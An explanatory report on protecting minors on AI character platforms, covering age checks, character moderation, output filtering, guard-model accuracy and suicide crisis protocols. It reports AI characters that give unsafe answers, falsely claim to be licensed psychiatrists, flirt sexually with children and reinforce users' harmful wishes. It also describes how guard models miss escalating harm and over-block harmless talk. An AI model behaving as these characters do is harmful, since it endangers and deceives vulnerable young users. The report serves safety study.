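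An adult mistaken for a minor on Character.AI loses open-ended chat until she proves her age, whereas on ChatGPT she can carry on in teen mode. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* describes a similarly mild approach, in which people who decline to verify keep their messages and friends but can't open age-restricted areas. Operators can flag doubtful accounts more readily when the consequences for users are milder.

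It is hard to judge how well the selfie step works at either company. NIST's August 2025 results don't list Persona among the developers. Persona took part in the Australian trial, but the trial's main error tables combine results from several providers. Neither company's published description specifies a buffer, which also matters.

Appeals also let adults wrongly flagged as minors prove their age, but they don't catch minors misclassified as adults, who are never asked for a selfie or a document. An operator could estimate how many minors it misses by asking a random sample of apparent adults for proof of age. Some would refuse, and children might be more likely to, so the operator would have to count those who refuse as being of unknown age rather than as adults.

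### Choosing how readily to flag accounts

Small error rates in an age classifier can affect many users. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors, and its classifier correctly flags 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 10,000 minors and flag 135,000 accounts, 45,000 of which belong to adults. Adults would make up a third of flagged accounts despite the low error rate, because they outnumber minors nine to one.

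The operator can change the score at which it flags an account. A lower score flags more minors but also more adults. The middle row of the table shows the original setting, and the error rates in all three rows are invented.

| Setting | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only strong suspicions | 75% | 25,000 | 9,000 (1%) | 11% |
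| Original setting | 90% | 10,000 | 45,000 (5%) | 33% |
| Flag weak suspicions too | 97% | 3,000 | 135,000 (15%) | 58% |

Moving from the top row to the middle one catches 15,000 more minors and flags 36,000 more adults, or 2.4 adults for each extra minor. The next step catches only 7,000 more minors and flags another 90,000 adults, or about 13 for each extra minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the flagged adults. Asking 13 adults to take a quick selfie may be reasonable if it keeps one 13-year-old out of sexual role-play, but requiring them to upload their passports is harder to defend.

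The proportion of users who are minors matters too. If only 20,000 of the million accounts belonged to minors, the original setting would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. As an operator succeeds in keeping minors away, a larger share of its flags will therefore be wrong, even if the classifier is as accurate as before.

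Suppose that all 135,000 people flagged at the original setting take a selfie, and that the selfie check passes 2% of the minors and 30% of the adults. The check clears 13,500 adults but also lets 1,800 minors back in, bringing the number of minors with adult access to 11,800. The other 31,500 adults would have to show a document or accept the treatment meant for children. A wider buffer would let fewer minors back in but leave more adults with that choice.

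## Moderating the characters users create

An operator that knows which users are minors still has to decide which characters they may talk to. That is a large job on an open catalogue, where anyone can publish a character. Users had created more than 18 million characters on Character.AI by early 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over characters posing as doctors. An operator can check a character before publishing it, keep minors from finding it, or remove it later. These measures work best when the problem is visible in the character card, and less well when the card looks harmless but the character behaves inappropriately in conversation.

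### What users create

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) is the largest survey of an open catalogue. Between July 2024 and January 2025, Lee and Joseph collected just over 3 million public characters. Their program started with the people whose characters appeared on the home page, moved on to the accounts those people followed, and took up to five characters from each. They analysed 2.1 million English greetings, which are the characters' opening messages. Often there was little else to read, since only 33% of the characters had a long description and 4% had a definition, the field with room for a full personality.

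Between 25.5% and 53.8% of the characters came from an existing story or imitated a celebrity. The lower figure includes only characters with strong evidence of a source, such as a full name or two names from the same series, and the higher figure includes any character with a matching name. Animated series, including Japanese anime, accounted for 39% of the chats with such characters, and video games for 17%. Characters imitating real people, including K-pop singers, YouTubers and athletes, had 2.2 billion chats.

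Many greetings place the user in a relationship. The most popular romantic theme was a shy crush at school; others included jealous or abusive boyfriends and arranged marriages to mafia bosses. "Alice the Bully" had 259 million chats and "Psychologist" had 197 million, which put both characters in the top ten. In one group of greetings, someone discovers that the user has been self-harming and comforts them. Others let users role-play coming out as transgender or being calmed by a partner during an autistic meltdown. A rule against any mention of self-harm would remove the comforting scenes along with the dangerous ones.

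Two annotators who did not know the purpose of the exercise judged the user less powerful than the other people in the scene in 43% of greetings and more powerful in 17%.

Lee and Joseph think most of the catalogue is fairly harmless fan fiction. But they studied how people make characters, not how people use them, so they could not see whether a chat with a school-crush character stays innocent after the greeting. They also had no data on private characters, and their method probably favoured popular creators. Their sorting by theme was approximate, since human annotators agreed with it only 69% of the time. Still, the study shows that users make many characters involving romance, bullying, therapy and real people, so an operator has to make rules about them.

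### From rules to removal

Moderation starts with rules on what creators may not make. Rules help honest creators and give reviewers a standard to apply, but someone who wants to publish a forbidden character will ignore them, so the operator also needs to check the character card.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta moderated the characters people made for Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Automatic classifiers test each new character against a set of safety rules. If it fails any required rule, the system refuses to create it, so a character who coaches people to starve themselves, for example, should never reach the catalogue. The paper calls this "fail-closed", an engineering term for equipment that shuts when something goes wrong. If the classifiers' result is unclear, a human reviewer decides.

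Meta's classifiers run again when a creator edits a character, so people can't get a harmless character approved and then rewrite it without another check. Meta also runs safety checks when it updates the model, because an existing character can behave differently on a new model. Filters on live messages are a separate safeguard.

A check can only enforce the rules it is given. Under the Meta guidelines that Reuters reported, a classifier that made no errors could still have approved a character made for romantic talk with children. Nie and colleagues' account of the creation check gives other operators a useful design to copy, but it doesn't show how well the check worked because it includes no error rates.

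Human review is affordable if classifiers leave few enough cards for people to check. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per card. Reading 18 million cards would take 600,000 hours, or about 300 people working for a year. If the classifiers marked only 1% of the cards as doubtful, three people could read them in a year.

Reviewers can also start with the characters that people use most. In Lee and Joseph's collection, 1.6% of the characters, roughly 48,000, had over 80% of the chats. Four people could spend ten minutes on each of these characters within a year, but they would still miss obscure ones that plainly should not exist. "Bestie Epstein", a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, had only about 3,000 chats when Character.AI removed it in 2025.

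An operator can also show minors a smaller catalogue than adults see. It can hide characters that its checks have flagged, or show only those that a reviewer has approved. Showing only approved characters is safer because minors can't see a new character until somebody has reviewed it, but it gives them less choice and delays their access to new characters. The operator has to block minors from chatting with restricted characters as well as finding them in search, or they can get around the limit with a link from a friend. The automatic check also has to cover private characters, because a minor can make one for herself without using the catalogue.

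User reports can catch what the other checks miss, but only after someone has met the character and objected to it. A teenager enjoying a romance with a character twice her age is unlikely to report it, and nobody else sees the chat. Removed characters can return, because a card is a short text that anyone can paste in again. After Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI removed the Daenerys Targaryen character he had talked to and several related characters. An operator that removes a dangerous character should also search for its near-copies.

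### How often characters give unsafe answers

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, presented in February 2026, Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested how characters respond when a user asks for something harmful. They sampled 3,200 characters, taking 100 popular ones and 100 random ones from the default list on each of 16 popular services, including Character.AI, Talkie, PolyBuzz and JanitorAI.

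The test had 5,000 questions on 16 kinds of harm, from hate speech to fraud. Each character received 50 of them, each in a new chat. A language model acting as a judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The researchers also graded 500 answers by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 85%.

On average, the services gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7% on the same questions, and all of them stayed below 25%. Among the services, Joyland had the highest rate at 80% and LoveScape the lowest at just under 39%. Character.AI had the third lowest. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to an average of 46% of the questions about it.

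The comparison doesn't show why the characters did so much worse. The general-purpose models had no persona, whereas the services' characters had one and often ran on a different model. Testing GPT-4o with the same 3,200 cards would have helped to separate the effect of the persona from that of the model.

Popular characters had higher unsafe rates than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 services. The difference was up to about 10 percentage points and was statistically significant on eight services, including Character.AI. A service that recommends its most popular characters to newcomers will therefore tend to recommend less safe ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures may make characters less appealing, which would give operators a reason not to adopt them.

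Some kinds of character did worse than others on the same service.

| Trait | Unsafe response rate compared with the service's average |
|---|---|
| Villain, criminal or sex worker | More than 15 percentage points higher |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About 13 points higher |
| Enemy of the user | 8 points higher |
| Lover of the user | 7 points higher |
| Dislikes the user | 5 points higher |
| Friend of the user | 4 points lower |
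| Child | 10 points lower |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About 10 points lower |

These are associations, and the traits overlap. Child characters, for instance, are never meant to produce adult content, which may explain part of their lower rate. A character's race made almost no difference.

Such a catalogue would be unsafe even without the villains. On a service with the average unsafe-answer rate of 65%, a humble character would still give unsafe answers to about 55% of the questions, and a cruel one to about 78%. That 23-point gap is half the gap between the services and the general-purpose models, so an operator would probably improve safety more by changing the model and its instructions than by banning particular personalities.

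The traits are still useful for deciding which characters to check. Wei and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a character would be one of the less safe ones, based on its traits, its popularity and whether it allowed adult content. They labelled a character "unsafer" if its unsafe rate was more than one standard deviation above the average, and "safer" if it was below the average. The best version scored an F1 of 0.81 on characters it had not seen in training.

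An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged characters that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe characters that the program flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score is 1 if the program makes no mistakes, and it is low if either measure is low. A score of 0.81 could mean that 81% of the flags are right and the program catches 81% of the unsafe characters, or that 70% of the flags are right and it catches 96%. The study reports only the combined score, so an operator couldn't tell from it how many creators would be falsely accused.

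The predictor would probably do worse on a real catalogue, because the researchers left out characters that fell between the two labels, which are the hardest to classify. Each character answered only 50 questions, so the labels were also uncertain. A character with a true unsafe rate of 65% could easily score from 52% to 78% by chance. Predictions for single kinds of harm were weaker, and the best score for adult content, which matters a great deal for minors, was 0.59. Platforms could reasonably use a predictor like this to decide which cards a person reads first, but they shouldn't let it reject cards on its own.

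The 65.1% is the share of unsafe answers to questions chosen because models find them hard, so it does not show how often characters say unsafe things to children. Many of the questions were about topics such as hacking or financial fraud, which few children ask about, and none of the 16 categories is specifically about self-harm, eating disorders or grooming. Several of the services are for adults, which may have raised the average, although LoveScape hosts adult characters and had the lowest rate. The researchers did not use minors' accounts, so they did not test versions made for teenagers. On the other hand, they asked single questions in new chats, which would miss any harm that builds up over a long conversation.

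### Real people and offenders

In October 2024 Character.AI removed a character based on Jennifer Crecente, a teenager whose ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. Her father had found it and told the company. The company also removed characters imitating Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old murdered in 2023, and Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14.

A classifier that doesn't recognise a murdered girl's name may not distinguish a character card for her from one for an invented girl. An operator can block the names of known victims, but it would have to update the list constantly, and other people share those names. A ban on imitating private people without their consent would also cover a pupil who makes a character of a classmate to humiliate her, but such a ban is harder to enforce than to justify. The operator will often depend on relatives or victims to report these characters, so it should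 let people complain without an account and act quickly on their complaints.

Celebrity characters are easier to recognise, but banning them would take more away from users, as the 2.2 billion chats suggest. Fans wrote stories about real singers long before AI. Parents and psychologists interviewed by Yu and colleagues worried that a harmful celebrity character could blur fiction and reality or damage the person's reputation. The imitation of Patrick Mahomes that offered a 15-year-old marijuana raises both concerns. An operator could allow historical figures and clear parody while banning romance with any real person, at least for minors.

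Offenders present a different problem, because a pupil might have good reason to question a dictator for a history project. The name "Bestie Epstein" showed that the character offered friendship. Character.AI also hosted characters imitating school shooters and Jimmy Savile, the British television presenter accused of sexually abusing children. An operator could ban characters that present an offender as a friend, a lover or a hero. It could also exclude recent offenders altogether for minors, and little would be lost.

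### False doctors

A character with a harmless-looking card can still make dangerous claims, as Pennsylvania alleged in a lawsuit filed in May 2026. A state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry", found many characters and picked Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The Pennsylvania Department of State alleges that Emilie mentioned depression, offered him an assessment, said she was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave him an invalid licence number. By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

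Pennsylvania considers this the unlicensed practice of medicine and wants a court order to stop it immediately, according to a state press release. Character.AI says every chat carries prominent disclaimers that characters are not real people and that users shouldn't rely on them for professional advice. But Emilie's answers contradicted the disclaimers, and a distressed user might believe Emilie. The investigator was an adult, and Character.AI had already closed open-ended chat to minors, so the case does not show that children chatted with Emilie.

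*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA in which characters posing as doctors on five platforms (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. The reporter used existing characters where possible and otherwise wrote a description of a doctor. The models probably made up the numbers as part of playing the character, just as they would make up other details of a character's life.

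An operator could ban all doctor and therapist characters, but users would lose hospital dramas and much other harmless fiction. It could instead allow fictional doctors but forbid them to claim real qualifications or diagnose the user. Reviewers can enforce part of that rule by rejecting character cards that offer treatment. But they can't catch a false licence number this way if the character only makes one up when a user asks, as may happen.

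### Other people's heroes

Most characters from films, games and books are someone's intellectual property. In September 2025 Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters without permission, and the company took many of them down. If Lee and Joseph's estimates are right, removing all borrowed characters would cut the English catalogue by between a quarter and a half, though a small part of that share is based on real people.

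Copyright rules are a poor way to keep children safe, because a licensed character can still say something harmful and an unlicensed one may be harmless. But characters from children's films attract young children, who already trust them, and some of the characters that had sexually explicit conversations with Juliana Peralta came from children's stories. An operator that hosts such characters should therefore test them to the standard it would use for a product aimed at children, whatever the licence allows.

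### Film-style ratings and open cards

Some of the parents and psychologists interviewed by Yu and colleagues wanted characters to carry film-style ratings, such as PG, PG-13 or R. One suggestion was to give each character the rating of its source, so that a killer from an R-rated horror film would be off limits to a 16-year-old. Parents already understand these labels, and a rating lets an operator restrict a frightening character to adults instead of deleting it.

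Raters can watch a finished film, but they can't review all of a character's lines in advance because the model writes them during the chat. A princess from a film for all ages would receive the mildest rating, even though nothing in the film controls what the model writes for her. Some interviewees also said that familiar characters could turn out unexpectedly adult or manipulative in AI form. The 46% failure rate among characters that were supposed to avoid adult content shows how unreliable a label can be. A rating would be more trustworthy if the operator based it on test conversations and repeated them whenever the card or the model changed.

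The interviewees also wanted operators to disclose what a character's designer intended and which values and behaviour it models. One complained, "We really don't know what their input is." According to Wei and colleagues, most characters' profiles do not reveal the full definition. If the definition were public, a parent could see that a "sweet boyfriend" has instructions to be possessive. But many definitions are short and the model supplies the rest, so publishing them would often reveal little else. Creators may also object that others could copy their work.

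Wei and colleagues instead propose specific warnings, such as one saying that a character may use toxic language. They cite research suggesting that general content warnings may not reduce distress and can make people more anxious beforehand. Neither study tested whether teenagers would pay attention to a rating, a warning or an open card.

### Room for villains

Strict rules can make characters dull. When Character.AI tightened its restrictions and deleted characters in late 2024, some users complained that the remaining characters lacked personality. Despite their findings, Wei and colleagues do not want to remove every unsafe conversation, and write that a world of only "good" characters "would lack depth". Many children's books include murderers and tyrants, so it would be odd to hold chatbot villains to a higher standard than the pirates in *Treasure Island*.

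But a pirate on a character platform, unlike one in a book, can answer the user. Wei and colleagues accept that users may expect a criminal character to be offensive, but are concerned when it also gives advice on committing real crimes. The same distinction works for children. A pirate can threaten to burn down Bram's café without harming Ines, the girl who chats with him. Being a villain does not excuse him if he tells her how to start a real fire, or that she is worthless and should stop eating.

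Alice the Bully is harder to classify, because she insults users and that seems to be why they talk to her. Some may be practising how to stand up to a real bully, while others may hear the same insults at school every day. An operator could reasonably keep her from younger teenagers and let older ones decide whether to talk to her. A reviewer can tell from the character card that Alice will be unkind, but would have to read her conversations to find out whether she goes further than that.

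## Filtering what a character says

A reviewer who approves a character card can't know what the model will write as that character, so the operator also has to check conversations as they happen. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups the usual methods into changes to a model's training data, controls inside the model, and filters on the text that enters and leaves it. An operator can combine these methods, and each catches some things the others miss.

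### One message through the layers

Suppose Ines writes to Bram, the invented ship's cook: "Skipped lunch again. That's all week. Don't tell anyone, shipmate."

A guard model checks her message first and labels it a possible eating problem. The service could block the message, but a girl who confides something and gets an error message may not confide it again. It would do better to pass the message on with an instruction to answer carefully. This first check is the only one that can act before the model writes anything. It catches what users ask for or reveal about themselves, but not a harmful reply to a harmless message such as "What happens next?"

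The model then receives the operator's instructions along with Bram's card and the conversation. The instructions might forbid characters from praising weight loss or promising to keep secrets, and the operator can give minors a stricter set. This is the quickest layer to fix because the operator can rewrite the instructions in minutes. But after 200 messages, they are only a small part of the text the model continues.

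Developers also train the model to give some kinds of answer rather than others, so it may avoid encouraging a child to go hungry even if no instruction mentions food. Training can cover situations that nobody thought to write a rule for, but correcting a mistake takes more training and testing. Character.AI used this approach when it gave under-18s a separate model.

Suppose the model has Bram answer Ines, "Your secret's safe below deck." The line is charming on its own, but here Bram would be promising to hide what may be an eating disorder. A second check, on the reply, can catch this if the guard model also receives Ines's message. This is the only layer that checks the exact words about to reach her, and the guard model doesn't have to stay in character.

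After checking a reply, the service shows it, blocks it, has the model rewrite it or replaces it with a prepared message. If a child asks a sailor character to keep secret that they aren't eating, the rewritten reply might be "Can't promise that, shipmate. Nobody sails hungry. Who at home could you tell?" Checking a whole reply takes time, so a service that displays words as the model produces them must either slow down or withdraw lines that a child has already read.

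### Why role-play makes filtering harder

Safety rules sometimes require a character to stop a story it is meant to continue. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) describes how a woman called Vanniall tested whether Meta's chatbot Muse would halt a role-play about a fan who pushes boundaries. Muse encouraged the behaviour instead. The test did not involve a child, but the same tendency to continue the scene would affect a chat with one.

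Fiction also causes false alarms. YouthSafe, the guard model that Yu, Liu and colleagues built for young people's chats, flagged a scene in which the horror-film killer Michael Myers told a young user that they were braver than his other victims. The words "victims" and "murder" often indicate danger, but they are normal in a horror story.

Harm can also build up through many mild turns. A character may compliment a girl on Monday, call her unusually mature on Wednesday and by Friday suggest that her friends don't understand her. YouthSafe judges one exchange at a time, so it can't detect such a sequence. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that the share of unsafe conversations rose from about 10% with one reply to 28% with seven.

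Even if the risk per turn stays the same, long conversations give the layers more chances to fail. In an invented example, a character writes a harmful reply in 1% of turns and the filters miss a tenth of those, so 0.1% of turns bring the user a harmful reply. If the turns are independent, the chance that a conversation of 200 turns contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. To get that down to 1%, the operator would have to cut the failure rate per turn to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

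Turns in a real conversation are not independent, because one harmful reply tends to make others more likely. The same number of harmful replies might therefore be concentrated in fewer conversations. The layers are not independent either, since a harmful reply too subtle for the model's training to prevent may also be too subtle for the guard model to catch.

Agreement is the hardest harm to filter, because each reply may be kind. One expert told Yu and colleagues about a chat in which the character kept supporting a teenager's wish to return to an ex, despite clear risks. Another warned that a character's constant affirmation could reinforce delusions. YouthSafe failed to flag an exchange in which a young user hoped to marry a girl and the character replied that with enough effort it might well happen. The researchers had labelled this as undue influence, but a caring relative might say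 the same thing. Whether such a reply does harm depends on how often the character says it and what else is going on in the user's life, and neither is visible in a single exchange.

### Turning a policy into labels

A guard model learns what counts as harmful from labelled examples. People or other models produce the labels by applying a written policy. The policy needs categories, definitions and examples of borderline cases, because two people applying a rule as vague as "nothing inappropriate" will label the same reply differently.

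Yu, Liu and colleagues started with a list of 84 risks and 3,999 exchanges from the chats of 15 people aged 13 to 21. Three researchers each labelled the same 15% of the exchanges, compared their answers and rewrote unclear definitions, then divided up the rest. In that first round, their agreement on whether an exchange was risky was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. They added seven risks the list had missed and grouped all 91 into 11 categories.

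Only 918 of the real exchanges were risky, so the team used language models to generate thousands more, then trained YouthSafe on both the real and generated exchanges. The generated exchanges mainly helped YouthSafe detect harm. Without them, it caught 67% of risky exchanges instead of 89%.

Human reviewers can use the same definitions when a parent complains about a reply, and the chat model's developers can use them to decide which replies to reward in training. A questionable definition therefore affects filtering, human review and training. One of the seven added risks is an AI giving relationship advice, so a character who tells a shy boy to just say hello might count as risky. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) counts a sexual conversation as unsafe even if the user enjoys it. That rule suits a service for minors but would be strange for one that offers romance to adults.

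### Meta's guidelines

Labels can also accurately reflect a bad policy. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the story, says the document had more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The document permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to praise a child's attractiveness, but it forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

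A contractor who followed these rules would have marked a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable. A model trained on such labels could flirt with children, and a reviewer who checked its replies against the same rules would find no violation.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said the company should never have allowed such conversations and admitted it had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta declined to provide the updated document.

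Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the document's statement that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Perhaps they didn't read every example in its 200 pages. The document also said that its standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. That caveat is reasonable for a minimum standard, but this minimum was far too low.

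The leak doesn't show how many children received such replies. But according to a news report on LexisNexis, the Wall Street Journal found in April 2025, four months before the leak, that Meta's chatbots were engaging in sexual role-play. The same report quotes Nick Clegg, Meta's former head of global affairs, on the possibility that teenagers would use its AI companions mainly for sexual chats: "Is that really what we want these products to be known for".

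Business Insider later obtained Meta's revised guidelines for contractors. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, they bar romantic role-play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, as well as anything that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. New guidelines don't change a model already trained under the old ones. Meta had announced in August that it was retraining its characters to add guardrails, Engadget noted the following January, when the company suspended teenagers' access to them.

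Meta has also said that the PG-13 film rating will guide its AI products for teenagers, according to Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*. A rating can't replace detailed rules, because many PG-13 films contain a love story and the revised guidelines forbid a chatbot to act one out with a 15-year-old.

### How well guard models work

Liao and colleagues trained a guard model called CompanionGuard on conversations in which a character eventually gave a harmful reply. If the fourth reply was the first harmful one, for example, they used the conversation through the third reply as a "safe" example and the conversation through the fourth as an "unsafe" one, and discarded the rest. The two examples differ by a single turn, which should help the model learn where a conversation goes wrong.

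CompanionGuard scored a macro-F1 of 68.31 out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of 14 F1 scores, one for safe replies and one for each of 13 harms, so a rare harm counts as much as a common one. The next-best guard model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, scored 37.36. The best alternative overall was Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, which scored 57.21, about 11 points behind CompanionGuard.

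The table shows how often several models correctly answered the simpler question of whether something was harmful at all. The percentages are calculated from the scores and case numbers the two teams published. Each model received the list of harms for its test.

| Model | Test | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouthSafe | Yu, Liu and colleagues | 89% | 21% |
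| Aegis | Yu, Liu and colleagues | 66% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yu, Liu and colleagues | 8% | 1% |
| CompanionGuard | Liao and colleagues | 74% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Liao and colleagues | 82% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Liao and colleagues | 46% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Liao and colleagues | 16% | 3% |

Llama Guard 3, a free guard model from Meta, rarely raises a false alarm but misses most harmful cases in both tests. An operator that installed it and saw few complaints about blocked messages might wrongly conclude that its characters were behaving well. CompanionGuard, a retrained version of Llama Guard 3, caught 74% of harmful cases, up from 16% before the retraining.

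Both specialised models had an advantage because they were trained on examples from the same sources as the test. CompanionGuard's macro-F1 fell to 41.52 on the real Replika conversations in AICompanionBench. The YouthSafe paper puts all 8,450 invented exchanges in the training set, but also puts 2,124 invented exchanges in the test set. This may be an error in the description, but if some exchanges were in both sets, YouthSafe's 89% is too high.

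False alarms would be a bigger problem on a real service than in the YouthSafe test, because nearly two-thirds of the test exchanges were harmful, whereas most real ones are probably harmless. If one exchange in 100 were harmful, YouthSafe would correctly flag 89 out of 10,000 exchanges and wrongly flag about 2,100, so only one flag in 25 would be right. Everyday chat may be easier to recognise as harmless than the test material, but the false alarm rate would have to fall a long way before most flags were correct.

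Ren and colleagues gave 20 general-purpose models 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit, and asked them to identify the category of harm, if any, in each. The models chose the right category for 26% to 86% of the conversations. Most did well on explicit material such as sex and drugs, but the highest precision any model reached for manipulation was 75%. Manipulation works through implication, so it may not be evident in any single sentence.

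Models wrongly flagged between 3% of harmless conversations and 90%, the rate for Mistral Medium 3, which flagged 417 out of 465. The model with the 3% rate was not a better choice, because it put only about half of all the conversations in the right category. Some models labelled as physical aggression a harmless story in which the character slips away while a group of people attack each other.

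These conversations were harder than average because Ren and colleagues kept only those that at least four of six screening models had flagged as unsafe. One person decided the final labels and revised them after comparing them with the models' majority vote. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that results varied widely between models. That variation suggests that operators should test a model on conversations from their own platform before relying on it.

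A guard model may also miss a harm because it wasn't designed to detect it. Kong tested three Llama Guard models on 65 harmful and 65 harmless requests about school, and they caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful ones. But 37 of the harmful requests were about cheating, which is not among Llama Guard's standard categories and matters little for a character like Bram. The test therefore shows the need to match a guard model to the service, but it is weaker evidence of how often one would miss harm in a chat with a character.

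### Refusing or changing the subject

The simplest response to a flagged message is a fixed refusal. It is clear and easy to test, and the model can't make it worse by changing the wording. But one expert interviewed by Yu and colleagues thought that "I cannot proceed any further" would be a "buzzkill", and wanted the character to find a reason within the story to leave the scene. For example, a character such as Bram could hear the harbour bell and leave to check on the boats.

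Others suggested that characters ask questions instead of passing judgement. When a role-play turns romantic, for example, the character could ask what the teenager would want from a first relationship and what they would feel comfortable with. One expert wanted a pop-up telling the child to disregard any bad reply that got through. Meta's leaked guidelines also suggested a kind of redirection, answering one request for a sexualised picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

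Redirection keeps a teenager in the conversation, which is helpful if she needs to talk but less helpful if she has already been chatting for three hours. She may also not realise that she has reached a limit, so she may try again. The model has to write the redirecting scene itself, so that reply needs checking too. The study interviewed adults about other people's chats and did not test whether teenagers respond better to redirection than to a refusal.

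Redirection seems the better choice when a story is drifting towards romance or gore. If a child describes real abuse or shows signs of suicidal thoughts, or if the character has just said something dangerous, the service should drop the persona and reply plainly, so that the child doesn't have to work out whether the offer of help is part of the story. Signs of suicidal thoughts also need their own crisis protocol.

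### Blocking harmless conversations

Yu, Liu and colleagues consider missed harm worse than false alarms when the users are young. That is usually right for a single message, but false alarms add up over a conversation. At YouthSafe's rate, a harmless chat of 50 exchanges would set off about ten. If each one ended the conversation, the service would be almost unusable, and teenagers would learn which subjects to avoid.

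The subjects a filter blocks may be the ones children most need to discuss. The parents and experts in the interview study thought a character could be a useful private outlet for questions about friends, gender identity or sexual orientation, especially for teenagers who feared a person would break their confidence. According to the study, keyword filters can block beneficial conversations while missing harmful ones in innocent language. A filter that reacts to "death" might cut off a boy whose grandfather has just died, and one that reacts to the names of body parts might stop a girl asking about her first period.

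A policy can avoid some of this by restricting how a character handles a subject rather than banning the subject. Meta's revised guidelines, for example, let its chatbots discuss abuse but not enable or encourage it. However, the guidelines bar advice to minors about romantic or intimate contact. Read strictly, that rule would stop a chatbot from helping a 15-year-old work out how to turn down a kiss.

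Adults disagree about what is harmful, so better wording can't settle every case. If a character accepts a boy's attraction to other boys, an expert might consider that supportive while a conservative parent might consider it harmful. One expert suggested that the character ask what the boy's family thinks. This avoids taking sides, but a boy who is afraid to tell his family might not welcome the question. Yu and colleagues propose settings that parents can adjust to their values. But an operator that lets parents block the subject of identity altogether takes this outlet away from teenagers who may have nobody at home to ask.

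Parents also tended to worry after a single mention of a troubling subject, while experts looked for repetition or escalation. A filter that checks one message at a time can detect only single mentions. To detect repetition or escalation, it would need to compare conversations over days or weeks, which means storing more of what a child has said.

An operator can reduce the damage from false alarms by blocking only serious harms that the guard model flags with high confidence. A weaker flag could instead add an instruction to be careful, as with Ines's missed lunches. If the flag was wrong, and she had only been too busy rehearsing for a school play to eat, Bram would be slightly more cautious and she could carry on talking.

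## Responding to a child at risk of suicide or self-harm

A filter can block a dangerous reply, but a child who may be suicidal also needs help from a person. A crisis protocol is the steps a service takes to notice the danger, respond to the child and connect her with someone who can help. In 2026 tests, popular characters handled these conversations badly, and the best general assistants did much better. People disagree about when a service should tell a parent.

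### The steps of a protocol

The service first has to notice the signs, which may be spread over several days. Suppose Ines jokes to Bram, the invented ship's cook, that nobody would miss her. Two days later she mentions giving away her guitar, and at the weekend she thanks him for everything. A guard model that reads one message at a time might pass all three, so the service needs to remember earlier signs. Adam's Law permits this even when a child's memory setting is off, because the statute, as GovBuddy reproduces it, doesn't count information needed for a child's safety as conversational memory.

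Next the service judges how urgent the danger is. Clinicians often use the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a short set of questions that separates five levels of suicidal thinking. From lowest to highest, these are a wish to be dead, general thoughts of suicide, thoughts about how to do it, some intention to act, and a definite plan with the intention to carry it out. Separate questions cover past attempts and preparations. A child who intends to act, has a plan or has recently attempted suicide needs urgent help. Chatbot tests use the same distinction between thinking and planning, usually in a simpler form.

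The service then ends the role-play and asks directly, for example: "I'm an AI, and I've stopped our story because I'm worried about you. Are you thinking about suicide?" Research has not found that asking about suicide puts the idea into someone's head. The rest of the message should take the child's feelings seriously without agreeing that her situation is hopeless.

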